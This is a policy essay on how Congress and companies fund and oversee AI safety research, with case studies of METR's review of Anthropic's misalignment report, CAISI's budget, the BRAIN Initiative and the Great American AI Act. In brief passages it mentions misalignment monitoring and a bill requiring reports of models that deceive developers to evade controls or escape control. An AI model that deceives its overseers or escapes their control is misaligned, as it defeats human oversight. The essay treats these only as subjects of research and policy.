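In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gave a longer assessment of misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argued that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published by METR in October, thought the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training would prevent it. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

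The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Google, Meta and OpenAI have also allowed some outside scrutiny, joining Anthropic in a pilot assessment in early 2026, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

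All of this depended on the companies' permission. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, although it removed nothing. In November, METR had much deeper access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)). METR could still publish its main conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also disclosed that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

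SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to hold it to account. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges also points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR's reviews were more critical than this argument would suggest, but its frankness does not give it a legal right of access.

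Public money could pay for more evaluators and make them less dependent on a few donors and personal connections. Congress would still need to give them access by law. It would also have to protect them from the government, since CAISI has had trouble publishing its own results. In a letter released in June 2026, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its tests of advanced models where possible, after reports that it had received orders to stop. He argued that leading AI companies trusted its experts (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

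His letter shows that a good relationship with industry can win a public body a defender. But by November CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Officials had also asked its staff to report informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). One official would find it harder to silence several evaluators outside government, each funded by a grant that includes a right to publish.

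### Research instead of rules

Industry support can also harm a research field. American cigarette companies set up a research committee in 1954 and for decades told the public that scientists had not proved smoking caused cancer. An AI company could similarly praise safety research while arguing that regulation should wait for it. OpenAI's 2025 proposal, which linked voluntary cooperation to relief from state laws, came close to offering testing as a substitute for rules. A company that wants both research and regulation can show it by supporting a bill that contains both.

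The word "regulate" was dropped from the 2025 NIST letter, probably because the organisers were adapting to the new administration. In 2024 the signatories had asked for money to "safeguard, regulate, and promote AI". Industry influence is a less likely explanation, because nearly all the companies that signed in 2024 were missing from the 2025 letter.

Companies may also steer research toward problems that help their products. Sematech's members chose common projects and increasingly worked on the equipment and materials they bought from suppliers, which was reasonable for a consortium meant to help chip makers. An AI consortium controlled by its members would probably study how to make models follow instructions and resist misuse, and neglect tests that might show a model was too dangerous to release.

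A simple protection is to let companies fund research without choosing the projects. Independent reviewers could select the research, and grantees could publish without a company's approval. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists published a proposal for a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund AI auditors and assign them to companies, so that a company could not pick a lenient one. Companies might contribute less under these terms, but losing some of their money would be better than letting them control the results.

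Insurers have a different interest, because they lose money when a customer's AI system causes damage they cover. They could be useful allies for research that AI developers would rather avoid. Trout also describes critics' evidence that insurers have underpriced risks to win customers and encouraged companies to complete checklists instead of becoming safer. Insurers therefore need independent tests as well.

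Binding rules could increase industry's demand for public research. If Congress required an independent test before a company released a powerful model, developers would want tests that were quick and predictable, and testing firms would have guaranteed customers. Developers would also lobby for easy tests, so the people who design them should not depend on the companies for money. But the companies would have a lasting reason to care about NIST's budget. Judging by the letters, most of them do not have one now.

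## The BRAIN Initiative, from foundation workshops to federal budget cuts

Foundations, rather than companies, started the BRAIN Initiative, an American programme that develops tools for recording and altering brain activity. It went from a workshop in the English countryside to a presidential announcement in 19 months, and Congress later promised it ten years of extra money. Its budget still fell by more than half between 2023 and 2025, largely because Congress had let the extra money replace some of its regular funding.

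### From a country house to the White House

In September 2011, 25 scientists met at Chicheley Hall in Buckinghamshire to discuss how neuroscience and nanoscience could help each other. The Kavli and Gatsby foundations, the Wellcome Trust and the Allen Institute for Brain Science sponsored the meeting. In the last session, Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, proposed finding ways to record "every spike from every neuron" in a brain circuit, meaning every electrical pulse the neurons send. Several people objected that this was impossible, would cost too much, or would produce too much data to handle. Yuste (2017), in *The Origins of the BRAIN Initiative*, recalls that the geneticist George Church stood up, visibly upset, and replied that critics had said the same about the Human Genome Project. Five of the scientists drafted a proposal that evening.

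At a Washington meeting in January 2008, Yuste had urged policymakers to bring physicists and engineers into neuroscience, but his proposal "went nowhere". His 2011 proposal had a much more specific goal. Miyoung Chun, an officer at the Kavli Foundation, suggested sending it to the White House science office, where Tom Kalil, the son of two neuroscientists, was deputy director for technology and innovation. The office sent back comments the same day.

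The Kavli Foundation then paid for a series of small workshops, and more than 100 experts took part in the planning. A timeline in *Catalyzing public-private partnerships*, a Kavli presentation (Freeman, 2016), shows that the scientists also met officials from NIH and DARPA in December 2011 and from NIH and NSF in March 2012. These three agencies would have to pay, and their officials had more than a year to get used to the idea.

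In August 2012 Kalil asked the scientists why they couldn't cure schizophrenia and what neuroscience lacked. He told them to think about mankind, not their own laboratories. Most voters would understand a cure for schizophrenia, even though few would care about recording neurons. John Ngai, a Berkeley neuroscientist who joined the group, told Beier (*The BRAINs Behind Big Funding*, 2014) that Kalil pushed for a bigger project because he could sell it to the president as a "grand challenge".

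President Obama announced the BRAIN Initiative in April 2013, with about $110 million for the first year from NIH, DARPA and NSF. That was small compared with NIH's existing neuroscience spending, which was over $5 billion a year by Beier's figures.

NIH asked a new committee to plan the research, and none of the scientists who had proposed it had a seat. Yuste found this bittersweet and didn't apply for BRAIN grants because he didn't want to seem self-serving. The arrangement made it harder to accuse the founders of inventing a programme to pay themselves. The committee also held open meetings and added goals that appealed to more neuroscientists, such as mapping the brain's cell types. Its supporters asked for $4.5 billion over ten years.

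Yuste and the Kavli Foundation both have reason to exaggerate their part in the BRAIN Initiative. But the foundation ran a similar series of workshops before the White House launched the National Microbiome Initiative in May 2016, so the first success was probably not just luck. Both proposals went to the same administration, however, and a less receptive one might have ignored them.

### How the Cures Act money worked

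In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, a broad law on medical research and drug approval. It set out about $1.5 billion for BRAIN over fiscal years 2017 to 2026, with a different sum for each year. Appropriators still had to release the money annually, but it did not count against their spending ceiling, so they could provide it without cutting another programme.

BRAIN also had regular funding, called its base, in the budgets of the ten NIH institutes that run it. The table's figures through 2025 come from the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*, and those for 2026 come from *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in ‘bad’ NIH funding bill* (2026), an article in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site.

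| Fiscal year | Cures money | Base | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $152 million | $468 million | $620 million |
| 2023 | $450 million | $230 million | $680 million |
| 2024 | $172 million | $230 million | $402 million |
| 2025 | $91 million | $230 million | $321 million |
| 2026 | $195 million | $234 million | $429 million |
| 2027, if the base stays level | none | $234 million | $234 million |

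Congress did the lasting damage to BRAIN's budget in 2023, in what looked like the initiative's best year. It cut base funding by $238 million as Cures Act funding rose by $298 million, in effect freeing four-fifths of the increase for other programmes. BRAIN's total still rose by $60 million, so researchers had little reason to protest.

A year later the Cures money fell by $278 million, as the 2016 law had scheduled, and Congress did not restore the base. With a base of $468 million, BRAIN would have had $640 million in 2024 and $559 million in 2025. Congress might have cut the base eventually anyway, but if it had done so in a year without a big rise in Cures money, researchers would have lost their grants and complained.

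### The campaign to restore the base

BRAIN had political support in 2024. President Biden had requested $680 million for it, and a Senate committee report recommended the same amount, but the final law held its base funding at $230 million.

NIH could not make up the difference, and it told some researchers that it had deactivated their applications. Michael Dickinson of the California Institute of Technology learned in April 2024 that his proposal was unlikely to win a grant, although reviewers had scored it highly the previous autumn. He had kept his experiments going because he expected a grant, and a member of his staff had turned down another job, according to The Transmitter's *What neuroscientists should know* (2024). New applicants probably suffered most, as they had when the doubling of NIH's budget ended.

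The American Brain Coalition, an alliance that campaigns for brain research, asked Congress for $740 million for the BRAIN Initiative for 2025. It supported senators who were gathering signatures for a letter to appropriators, and House members had circulated a similar letter. But a 2023 budget deal allowed discretionary spending to grow by only 1 per cent that year. Earl Blumenauer, an Oregon Democrat who encouraged neuroscientists not to give up, sat on the House's tax committee rather than Appropriations, and he left Congress in January 2025. Congress then funded the whole year through a continuing resolution, and the initiative's base funding did not change.

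Supporters could have prepared earlier, because the end date had been in the law since 2016. In 2024 Christopher Rozell, a Georgia Tech engineer who had spoken at a briefing for Congress, admitted to The Transmitter, "We have not, as a community, talked about what comes next."

BRAIN's budget rose by a third for 2026, although President Trump had proposed cutting NIH by about 40 per cent. The increase is weak evidence that the campaign succeeded, because $104 million of the $108 million was Cures money that Congress had scheduled ten years earlier. The base rose by only $4 million. A larger budget also doesn't guarantee more grants. NIH had begun paying for more projects in full upfront, which contributed to a 37 per cent fall in the number of neuroscience grants it awarded in 2025.

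In March 2026, 150 organisations asked Congress to give BRAIN $468 million for 2027, the same as its base funding in 2022 (The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* (2026)). Most were patients' groups or medical and scientific societies, including charities for epilepsy, Parkinson's disease and ALS, and foundations for rare genetic conditions. Only four universities signed, although BRAIN money supports laboratories across the country. The coalition then planned an April briefing to show legislators treatments that had come out of the research.

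### What Congress has proposed for 2027

The House Appropriations Committee approved its health and education bill by 34 votes to 28 on June 9 (House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education Appropriations Act* (2026)). COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) shows NIH gaining $100 million. BRAIN's supporters were asking for $234 million more than the program's current base, which is more than twice the bill's increase for all of NIH.

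The Cures money ends with fiscal 2026, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative. The Senate's bill for 2026 split that money equally between the institutes for neurological disorders and mental health (FABBS's *Senate Advances Budgets for Health and Education Agencies* (2025)). For 2027, the House would give the neurological institute $62 million more and the mental health institute no increase. If the 2026 totals leave out the Cures money, as they appear to, spending the whole $62 million on BRAIN would replace less than a third of the $195 million it is losing. The ten institutes could move money to BRAIN from other research, but their grantees would object.

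The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version on November 16. Its health and education subcommittee has about $210 billion to divide, according to the committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*. Doubling BRAIN's base would take only about a tenth of 1 per cent of that, but schools, job training and disease control compete for the same money. The current stopgap expires on December 11, and negotiations over final 2027 funding were continuing in late November (Stand Up for Science Foundation, *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, 2026).

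NIH has kept offering new BRAIN grants in the meantime. On August 31 it gave teams of three to six investigators 38 days to apply for about $1 million a year, according to The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026). Teams that already work together will find that deadline much easier to meet than new teams will.

### Did BRAIN's supporters organise too late?

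The best time to fight was late 2022, when Congress was settling the 2023 budget. NIH's total was growing, and supporters only had to ask appropriators to leave $238 million where it was. By 2024 they were asking for new money under a tight spending ceiling, which was much harder.

Starting earlier might not have been enough, because the constituency is weaker than it looks from the 150 signatures. Few signatories would have to close if BRAIN shrank. An epilepsy charity also wants money for the neurological institute and for epilepsy research, and may care more about both than about BRAIN. Neuroscientists who lose a BRAIN grant can apply elsewhere in NIH, as the agency advised them to do in 2024.

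There is less evidence that the campaign prevented something worse. BRAIN's base funding survived the president's attempt to cut NIH in 2026, but Congress protected nearly all of the agency, including programmes that had no campaign. The extra $4 million in 2026, less than 2 per cent of the base, is the clearest sign that BRAIN's defenders had some effect.

### What AI safety researchers could copy

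BRAIN's start would be fairly easy to copy. Foundations could pay for workshops where researchers agree on a specific technical goal, and invite officials from the agencies that would fund it. AI safety donors have plenty of money for this. They would also need an official like Kalil, who wanted a large project and could take it to the president. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has so far focused on using AI for science, so researchers might do better to offer him ways to make those systems reliable than a programme on catastrophic risk.

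Keeping the founders off the planning committee would also help answer the charge of self-interest. This would be harder in such a small field, because a committee without the founders and their close colleagues might lack expertise.

Advocates for AI safety research cannot use BRAIN's promise to relieve disease. *From Discovery to Hope* (Montojo, 2026) cites a 2023 survey which found that 82 per cent of Americans had experienced a brain condition or were close to someone who had. Montojo, who runs the Dana Foundation and used to work at Kavli, also describes Adam Holbrook, a former army officer with severe post-traumatic stress. Researchers in a small trial gave him an implant that responds to activity in his brain. His flashbacks stopped, and he could watch the fireworks at Disneyland with his family. The trial needs confirmation in larger studies, but a legislator who meets Holbrook will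 remember him. AI safety advocates cannot introduce legislators to a similar beneficiary, because nobody can identify the people saved when an accident is prevented.

BRAIN could not get its base restored even with that advantage, so an AI safety programme should be very careful about accepting temporary money. Suppose the hypothetical $20 million programme receives an extra $30 million a year for five years, and appropriators respond by cutting its regular funding to $5 million. Its total rises to $35 million, and the grantees hire more people. When the extra money ends, the programme has $5 million, a quarter of what it started with. Its supporters would need to object to the cut in the first year, while the total was still going up.

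## A broad competitiveness bill or a separate budget line

BRAIN lost money partly because of the form in which Congress had promised it. Legislators can fund a research field in four main ways:

- A mention in a broad bill names the field among the things an agency may or should support, without giving a sum. The host is often a competitiveness bill, which funds many technology programmes on the ground of economic or strategic rivalry.
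- A set-aside reserves a fixed share or sum for the field inside a larger programme.
- A dedicated budget line is a sum that Congress appropriates separately, under the field's own name.
- A fund fixed years ahead gives a sum for each of several future years, as the 21st Century Cures Act did for BRAIN.

Early versions of the 2024 budget show the difference between encouraging research and naming a sum for it. In a list compiled by the Federation of American Scientists, a Senate committee "encourages" NSF to study AI transparency, while a House subcommittee offers NSF up to $20 million for research on AI explainability, which overlaps heavily with transparency. NSF could have satisfied either chamber without spending more, but with the House's figure a legislator could at least have asked how much of the $20 million it had spent.

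| Form | Ease of passage | Visibility to opponents | Protection from diversion | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention in a broad bill | Easy to add, if the bill passes | Low | Almost none | Poor |
| Set-aside | Moderate, because the host programme's other users lose money | Moderate | Good while the host programme lasts | Good only if the law defines what counts |
| Dedicated budget line | Hard | High | Good for one year | Good |
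| Fund fixed years ahead | Hardest | High when it passes and when it ends | Good until the end date, though regular funding may shrink | Good |

High visibility can be dangerous for a small programme. In the same list, a Senate committee proposed to eliminate $1 million for the Energy Department's Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office and to spend $135 million on AI research across the department's science programmes. The committee may have had good reasons to close the office, but it evidently did not object to funding AI research.

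### What Congress promised NSF in 2022

The CHIPS and Science Act is the best test of what a broad competitiveness bill delivers. Bankston, in *American Scientific Leadership Depends on Congress*, puts the law at $280 billion over ten years, including $200 billion for research and commercialisation. Most of that $200 billion was only authorised, so appropriators did not have to provide it. The table shows what they appropriated for NSF.

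| Fiscal year | Authorised for NSF | Appropriated |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $11.9 billion | $9.9 billion |
| 2024 | $15.6 billion | $9.1 billion |
| 2025 | $16.7 billion | $9.1 billion |
| 2026 | $17.8 billion | $8.75 billion |
| Total | $62.1 billion | $36.7 billion |

NSF received 59 per cent of the authorised total, but that figure overstates the act's effect, because the agency would have had a budget anyway. At its 2022 level of $8.84 billion a year, it would have received about $35.4 billion over the four years. The act authorised nearly $27 billion more than that, but Congress provided only about $1.4 billion more, or 5 per cent of the authorised increase. By 2026 NSF had less money than before the act passed.

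Chip makers did much better under the same law. Congress appropriated $52.7 billion for semiconductors in the act itself, spread over several years, so the companies did not have to ask for funding again each year. They could offer factories to particular states and credibly threaten to build them abroad instead. But a later administration can still redirect such a fund. In August 2025 the Commerce Department said it would take back up to $7.4 billion from Natcast, the non-profit that was supposed to run the law's main chip research centre.

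### Set-asides for genome ethics and nanotechnology safety

In 1988 James Watson, the first head of NIH's genome office, promised to spend about 3 per cent of the office's budget on the ethical, legal and social implications of mapping human genes. In 1993, the year after Watson left, Congress set a legal minimum of 5 per cent, so the commitment no longer depended on who ran the office.

The ethics funding then grew without anyone having to campaign for it. NIH's genome project had about $106 million in 1993 and $373 million in 2003, so a 5 per cent share rose from $5.3 million to nearly $19 million. Scientists who wanted a bigger genome budget were in effect lobbying for the ethicists too. But the ethicists lost some independence, since the genome office chose the grants. A House committee complained in 1992 that the programme had no good way to turn its research into policy. The programme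 did eventually inform the 2008 law against genetic discrimination by employers and health insurers.

The National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates federal research on very small materials, had no such minimum. Its agencies reported spending $37.7 million on environmental, health and safety research in fiscal 2006, just under 3 per cent of a total of about $1.35 billion. But the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a research group in Washington, counted only about $13 million of work that was highly relevant to risk. GAO later found that 22 of the 119 reported projects, with about 18 per cent of the money, were not mainly about risk.

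In 2006 a coalition that included the chemical company DuPont, the NanoBusiness Alliance and the campaign group Environmental Defense wrote to appropriators asking for more research on nanotechnology safety. The companies had watched the public turn against genetically modified crops and feared the same for their products. By 2010 reported safety spending had reached about $92 million, nearly 5 per cent of the total. The increase can't be credited to the letter alone, because the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies and several members of Congress were pressing for the same thing. But AI safety researchers could copy this alliance, for example with a letter from an AI developer and a parents' group that asks for the same percentage.

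The two cases suggest that a set-aside needs to define which work qualifies, as well as how much money is reserved. If Congress reserved 5 per cent of an AI programme for "safety" without defining the term, an agency could fill the quota with projects it had already planned. An annual public list of the projects would let outsiders do for AI what the Washington researchers did for nanotechnology.

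### A worked comparison

Suppose advocates can put their effort into either a broad AI competitiveness bill that mentions safety or a separate budget line for safety research, but not both.

| | Broad bill | Separate line |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing | 50% | 15% |
| Sum in the bill | $2 billion | $100 million |
| Share that Congress then provides | 40% | 80% |
| Share that reaches safety research | 3% | 100% |
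| Expected money for safety research | $12 million | $12 million |

The expected sums are equal, but the risks differ. The broad bill has an even chance of providing $24 million, while the separate line will probably provide nothing but might provide $80 million. A field that needs to keep a few laboratories open should prefer the broad bill. The separate line might be a reasonable gamble if the field could use $80 million to build ten new laboratories, which would give it defenders in ten places.

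Small changes to the assumptions break the tie:

| Change | Broad bill | Separate line |
|---|---|---|
| Congress provides 5% of the broad bill's sum, as with NSF's promised increase | $1.5 million | $12 million |
| Only a third of the "safety" projects in the broad programme are about safety | $4 million | $12 million |
| The broad bill reserves 5% for safety | $20 million | $12 million |
| Opponents notice the separate line and cut its chance of passing to 5% | $12 million | $4 million |

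If the $2 billion were all new money, I would distrust the 40 per cent assumption first, given what happened to NSF.

Fifty per cent may also be too high. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

Adding a set-aside to the broad bill would probably make it harder to pass, because other researchers would lose money. With a 5 per cent set-aside, the broad bill is still a better option than the separate line as long as its chance of passing stays above 30 per cent.

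Whether the funding survives after the first year matters even more. Suppose safety work in the broad programme has a 60 per cent chance of lasting from each year to the next, because managers can quietly move the money, while the separate line has a 90 per cent chance. Over five years, the expected total for safety work is about $28 million under the broad bill and about $49 million under the separate line. If appropriators instead treat the separate line as an easy cut and the survival rates are reversed, the totals are reversed too. Which case is more realistic depends on whether anyone will defend the separate line.

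Advocates can also request a separate line every year, whereas Congress may take up a broad bill only once or twice in a decade. If each request had an independent 15 per cent chance, five requests would have a 56 per cent chance of at least one success. The requests aren't independent, since the same chair may refuse all five, but a failed request can still make the next year's more familiar.

### The Great American AI Act

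On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page bill that combined rules for AI developers with research, job training and cybersecurity. It also included preemption, meaning that federal law overrides state law. In a joint article quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the sponsors argued that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties".

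Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* shows how differently the draft treated various kinds of research:

- CAISI would have an authorisation of $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times its maximum for 2026, and could also charge fees to auditors and large developers.
- Interpretability would be one of several subjects for CAISI's voluntary guidelines on "AI security".
- The White House science office would run prize competitions on subjects including interpretability, chip design, border security and rewriting old government software.
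- NSF would run a grant programme for institutions outside the top 100 in federal research spending, to widen participation in AI research.
- The national AI computing resource would become permanent in law.

CAISI's $100 million was the only large sum for safety work, and it would also have to cover licensing auditors and writing regulations. Interpretability was mentioned but had no dedicated funding, and the science office could legally have given every prize to chip designers.

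In return, for three years states could not enforce laws that specifically regulated the development of AI models. They could still regulate how people use AI.

### The case for the trade

Many companies lobby for one national AI rulebook, but few lobby for safety research. If one bill had contained both, companies lobbying for the rulebook could have helped pass the research funding too. They place a very high value on preemption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an estimate by CCIA, a technology trade group, that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. That is 2,000 times the $300 million that the draft authorised for CAISI. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions, and nearly all of the saving is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, but it suggests that advocates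 could have asked for more money.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) makes the fullest argument for a deal. He called the draft the best publicly introduced federal framework for advanced AI. He argued that states cannot match the federal government's expertise, and that Congress should start before an emergency because building that expertise takes years. His example was Illinois, whose law requires audits of AI companies but lets each company pay its own auditor, with no agency to write detailed rules. Companies would tend to pick lenient auditors. Under the draft, CAISI could license auditors and set rules on conflicts of interest.

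Bullock thought replacing the state laws on catastrophic risk with stronger federal ones would be a very reasonable compromise. But he concluded that the draft as written would do more harm than good, because it would preempt much more than those laws.

### The objections

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) criticizes the distinction between developing a model and deploying it. If a state required that chatbots never encourage a child to commit suicide, a company might be able to comply only by training the model differently, so a rule that appears to cover deployment could also cover development. Demand Progress' *AI Preemption* (2026) argues that companies could recast almost any rule about an AI system's behaviour as a rule about development.

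Bullock's reading of the case law partly supports them. The Supreme Court once struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let states do. Courts might likewise judge AI laws by their effects instead of their wording. Bullock expected the draft to override laws in Texas and Colorado as well as the better-known safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. He was less sure about state laws on children's chatbots.

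Opposition to preemption was large and well organised. More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it (MacKenzie, *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*). Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Trahan's home state and, with its allies, gathered thousands of petitions from voters there (MacKenzie, *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*).

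In *The Flood*, Leicht thought this response went too far. He accepted that the draft would probably have failed anyway, but feared that other legislators willing to make hard compromises on AI safety would now expect an advertising campaign against them. That would hurt a field with few allies in Congress. But supporting the draft could have alienated the families harmed by chatbots, who want to keep strong state laws and whose help researchers may need.

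The trade had a more basic flaw as a way to fund research, because preemption would have taken effect by law while CAISI's $100 million a year was only an authorisation. If appropriators had provided only $40 million, the states would still have lost all of the powers in question. The sponsors could have fixed this by suspending preemption in any year when CAISI's appropriation fell below a stated minimum. Industry lobbyists would then have had a reason to defend CAISI's budget every year.

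The trade may also have been unnecessary to secure the funding. Congress had funded CAISI in 2026 without an authorising law, and Representative Scott Franklin, who supported the draft, said he was already seeking more money for 2027 through ordinary appropriations (Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The House science committee also approved separate bills for CAISI and the computing resource, neither of which required preemption.

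### What happened to the draft

Seven weeks later, on July 23, the sponsors introduced a narrower bill called the FRONTIER Act. It would override state laws on only three subjects: transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Capitol Releases carried a statement welcoming the consumer group Public Knowledge's support for the revised bill.

The new bill left out the research provisions, along with those on job training and cybersecurity. It would create an under secretary for AI security but appropriate no money for the job, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute. The commentary suggests that the sponsors may have included the research provisions in the draft to win support. But the sponsors may simply have divided the draft by committee, since the science committee was handling the research bills. Either way, the research provisions were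 easy to remove when the sponsors wanted a bill that could advance.

On November 19 Trahan announced a further revision that would preserve state laws stricter than the federal one. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, Congress had three serious proposals on advanced AI by December 4, and none would override stronger state laws. Obernolte had not formally joined the revised bill.

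Groups that rejected the June draft can therefore say that waiting improved the terms, though none of the three proposals has passed. The change is less helpful for research funding. Companies gain much less from a federal minimum than from a single national rulebook, so they have less reason to help pass a bill, and advocates can no longer count on industry's desire for preemption to help get research money through Congress.

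### The national AI computing resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which offers academics computing power, data and training, began as a pilot in 2024. In 2023, a federal task force estimated that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. The pilot's $30 million for 2026 is about 7 per cent of that annual amount.

NAIRR has unusually broad support. According to Roll Call, the House science committee voted 29 to 0 to make it permanent, and Obernolte, who also sponsored that bill, warned that advanced research might otherwise happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies. Researchers in every state can use it, including those at universities with no AI safety group.

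AI safety researchers have already benefited from the NAIRR pilot. Its first call for proposals asked for work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and 35 projects received computing time in May 2024. But officials chose that theme, and their successors could choose drug discovery or weather forecasting. Congress could make the benefit more secure by reserving part of NAIRR's computing time for research on the reliability and control of AI systems. A tenth would be worth about $3 million at the pilot's present size and $43 million at the size the task force proposed.

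This would probably be the easiest set-aside to win, because it needs no new money and the amount of computing time is simple to check. However, researchers would still need grants to pay salaries, and they could not use NAIRR to study companies' unreleased models unless the companies agreed.

### Calling safety "security" or "innovation"

Advocates can make either kind of bill easier to pass by renaming the research. The Federation of American Scientists noticed that both chambers justified the AI spending in their 2024 bills as support for American leadership and competitiveness, a rationale that tends to avoid partisan fights. The House committee's CAISI bill takes the same approach and would rename the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

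Much AI safety research can also be accurately described as security or innovation research. Work on detecting hidden flaws in a model can be called security research, because an enemy might have put the flaws there. Making AI agents reliable also supports innovation, since companies want to sell agents that customers trust.

Other subjects fit badly under the "security" label. A computer security reviewer may think that research on models that learn to deceive their developers during ordinary training belongs elsewhere, because there is no outside attacker. The reviewer may think the same of research on chatbots and teenagers' mental health. "Innovation" is a worse label for any study that might conclude that a company should not release its product. It also makes it easy for agencies to count almost anything as safety research, as the nanotechnology agencies did with some of their projects.

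The definitions in a bill matter more than its title. The FRONTIER Act's new official would be in charge of "AI Security", but the July version requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, or one that escapes their control, even if nobody is hurt. Both are central concerns of AI safety research. The June draft's summary of "AI security" lists interpretability, resistance to attack, supply chains and tampering, but doesn't mention deception or loss of control.

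Researchers could therefore accept the word "security" in exchange for text that states precisely what the money is for. An appropriations committee might, for example, direct NSF to spend at least $20 million on "detecting and preventing dangerous behaviour by AI models, whether it results from an attack, misuse or the model's own training". A Republican appropriator could defend this as national security spending, and an expert on deception by AI models could still win a grant.

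## How to tell whether AI safety research has lasting champions

Suppose an appropriations committee did direct NSF to spend that $20 million. Researchers would then want to know whether anyone would defend the money a year later. Speeches and new bills are a poor guide because they require little of a legislator. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported in September that members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow. Legislators' past actions on funding are better evidence, though each sign can mislead.

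| Sign | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The same members ask for the money every year | Their interest outlasts the news | Asking is cheap, and they may ask for many other things too |
| A supporter sits on the appropriations subcommittee | Someone can change the sum | The member may save their influence for another cause |
| Both parties support the programme | It could survive a change of control | They may agree only because nobody has had to give anything up |
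| Congress provides most of what supporters requested | The requests carry weight | Supporters may have asked for very little |
| The money has a floor instead of a ceiling | The agency has to spend it | The floor may equal what the agency already spends |
| The programme survives a budget meant to cut it | Someone fought for it | Congress may have been protecting the whole agency |
| The programme has its own statute | Officials cannot easily abolish it | The Office of Technology Assessment still has a statute, and closed in 1995 |
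| New champions replace those who leave | Support does not depend on one person | The successor may inherit the seat without the interest |
| A member accepts a cost | The cause ranks high among the member's priorities | The member may have paid that cost for a different goal, such as regulation |

The last sign is probably the most informative, because few people make a real sacrifice for something they don't care about. A big majority is much weaker evidence. The House voted overwhelmingly for the supercollider in 1989 and against it three years later.

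One determined subcommittee chair could also satisfy five of the nine tests by requesting the money every year, securing most of it, changing the specified amount from a maximum to a minimum, and defeating a proposed budget cut. All five tests could fail after the chair retired.

### CAISI's budget since 2024

In January 2024 four senators asked appropriators for $10 million to set up the AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. They were Democrats Martin Heinrich and Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. According to the law firm Akin's *“Group of Four” Call on Appropriators to Fund AI Safety Institute* (2024), they wrote just before congressional leaders announced that year's spending totals. The timing was good because the subcommittees had yet to divide the money.

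Congress agreed to the $10 million that March, even though it cut NIST's overall budget. In May 2024 the same four senators published an AI policy roadmap that called for $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defence. They do not appear to have made another joint request for the institute.

The Trump administration renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute in June 2025. According to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, the administration wanted to cut NIST's total budget by $325 million for 2026, but a House subcommittee added nearly $123 million.

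| Fiscal year | Main request | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million for a new AI Safety Institute, from four senators | Agreed to $10 million |
| 2025 | $47.7 million extra for NIST's AI work, from the Biden administration | Passed a full-year continuing resolution, without the increase |
| 2026 | A $325 million cut to NIST as a whole, from the Trump administration | Set a floor of $55 million for NIST's AI work and a ceiling of $10 million for CAISI |
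| 2027 | $73 million for AI, within a NIST budget cut by 54 per cent, from the Trump administration | Had not finished by early December 2026 |

CAISI's funding ceiling for 2026 was the same as its first-year budget, although AI companies had released far more capable models in the meantime. Its supporters preserved it through a change of president and name, but did not win it a larger budget.

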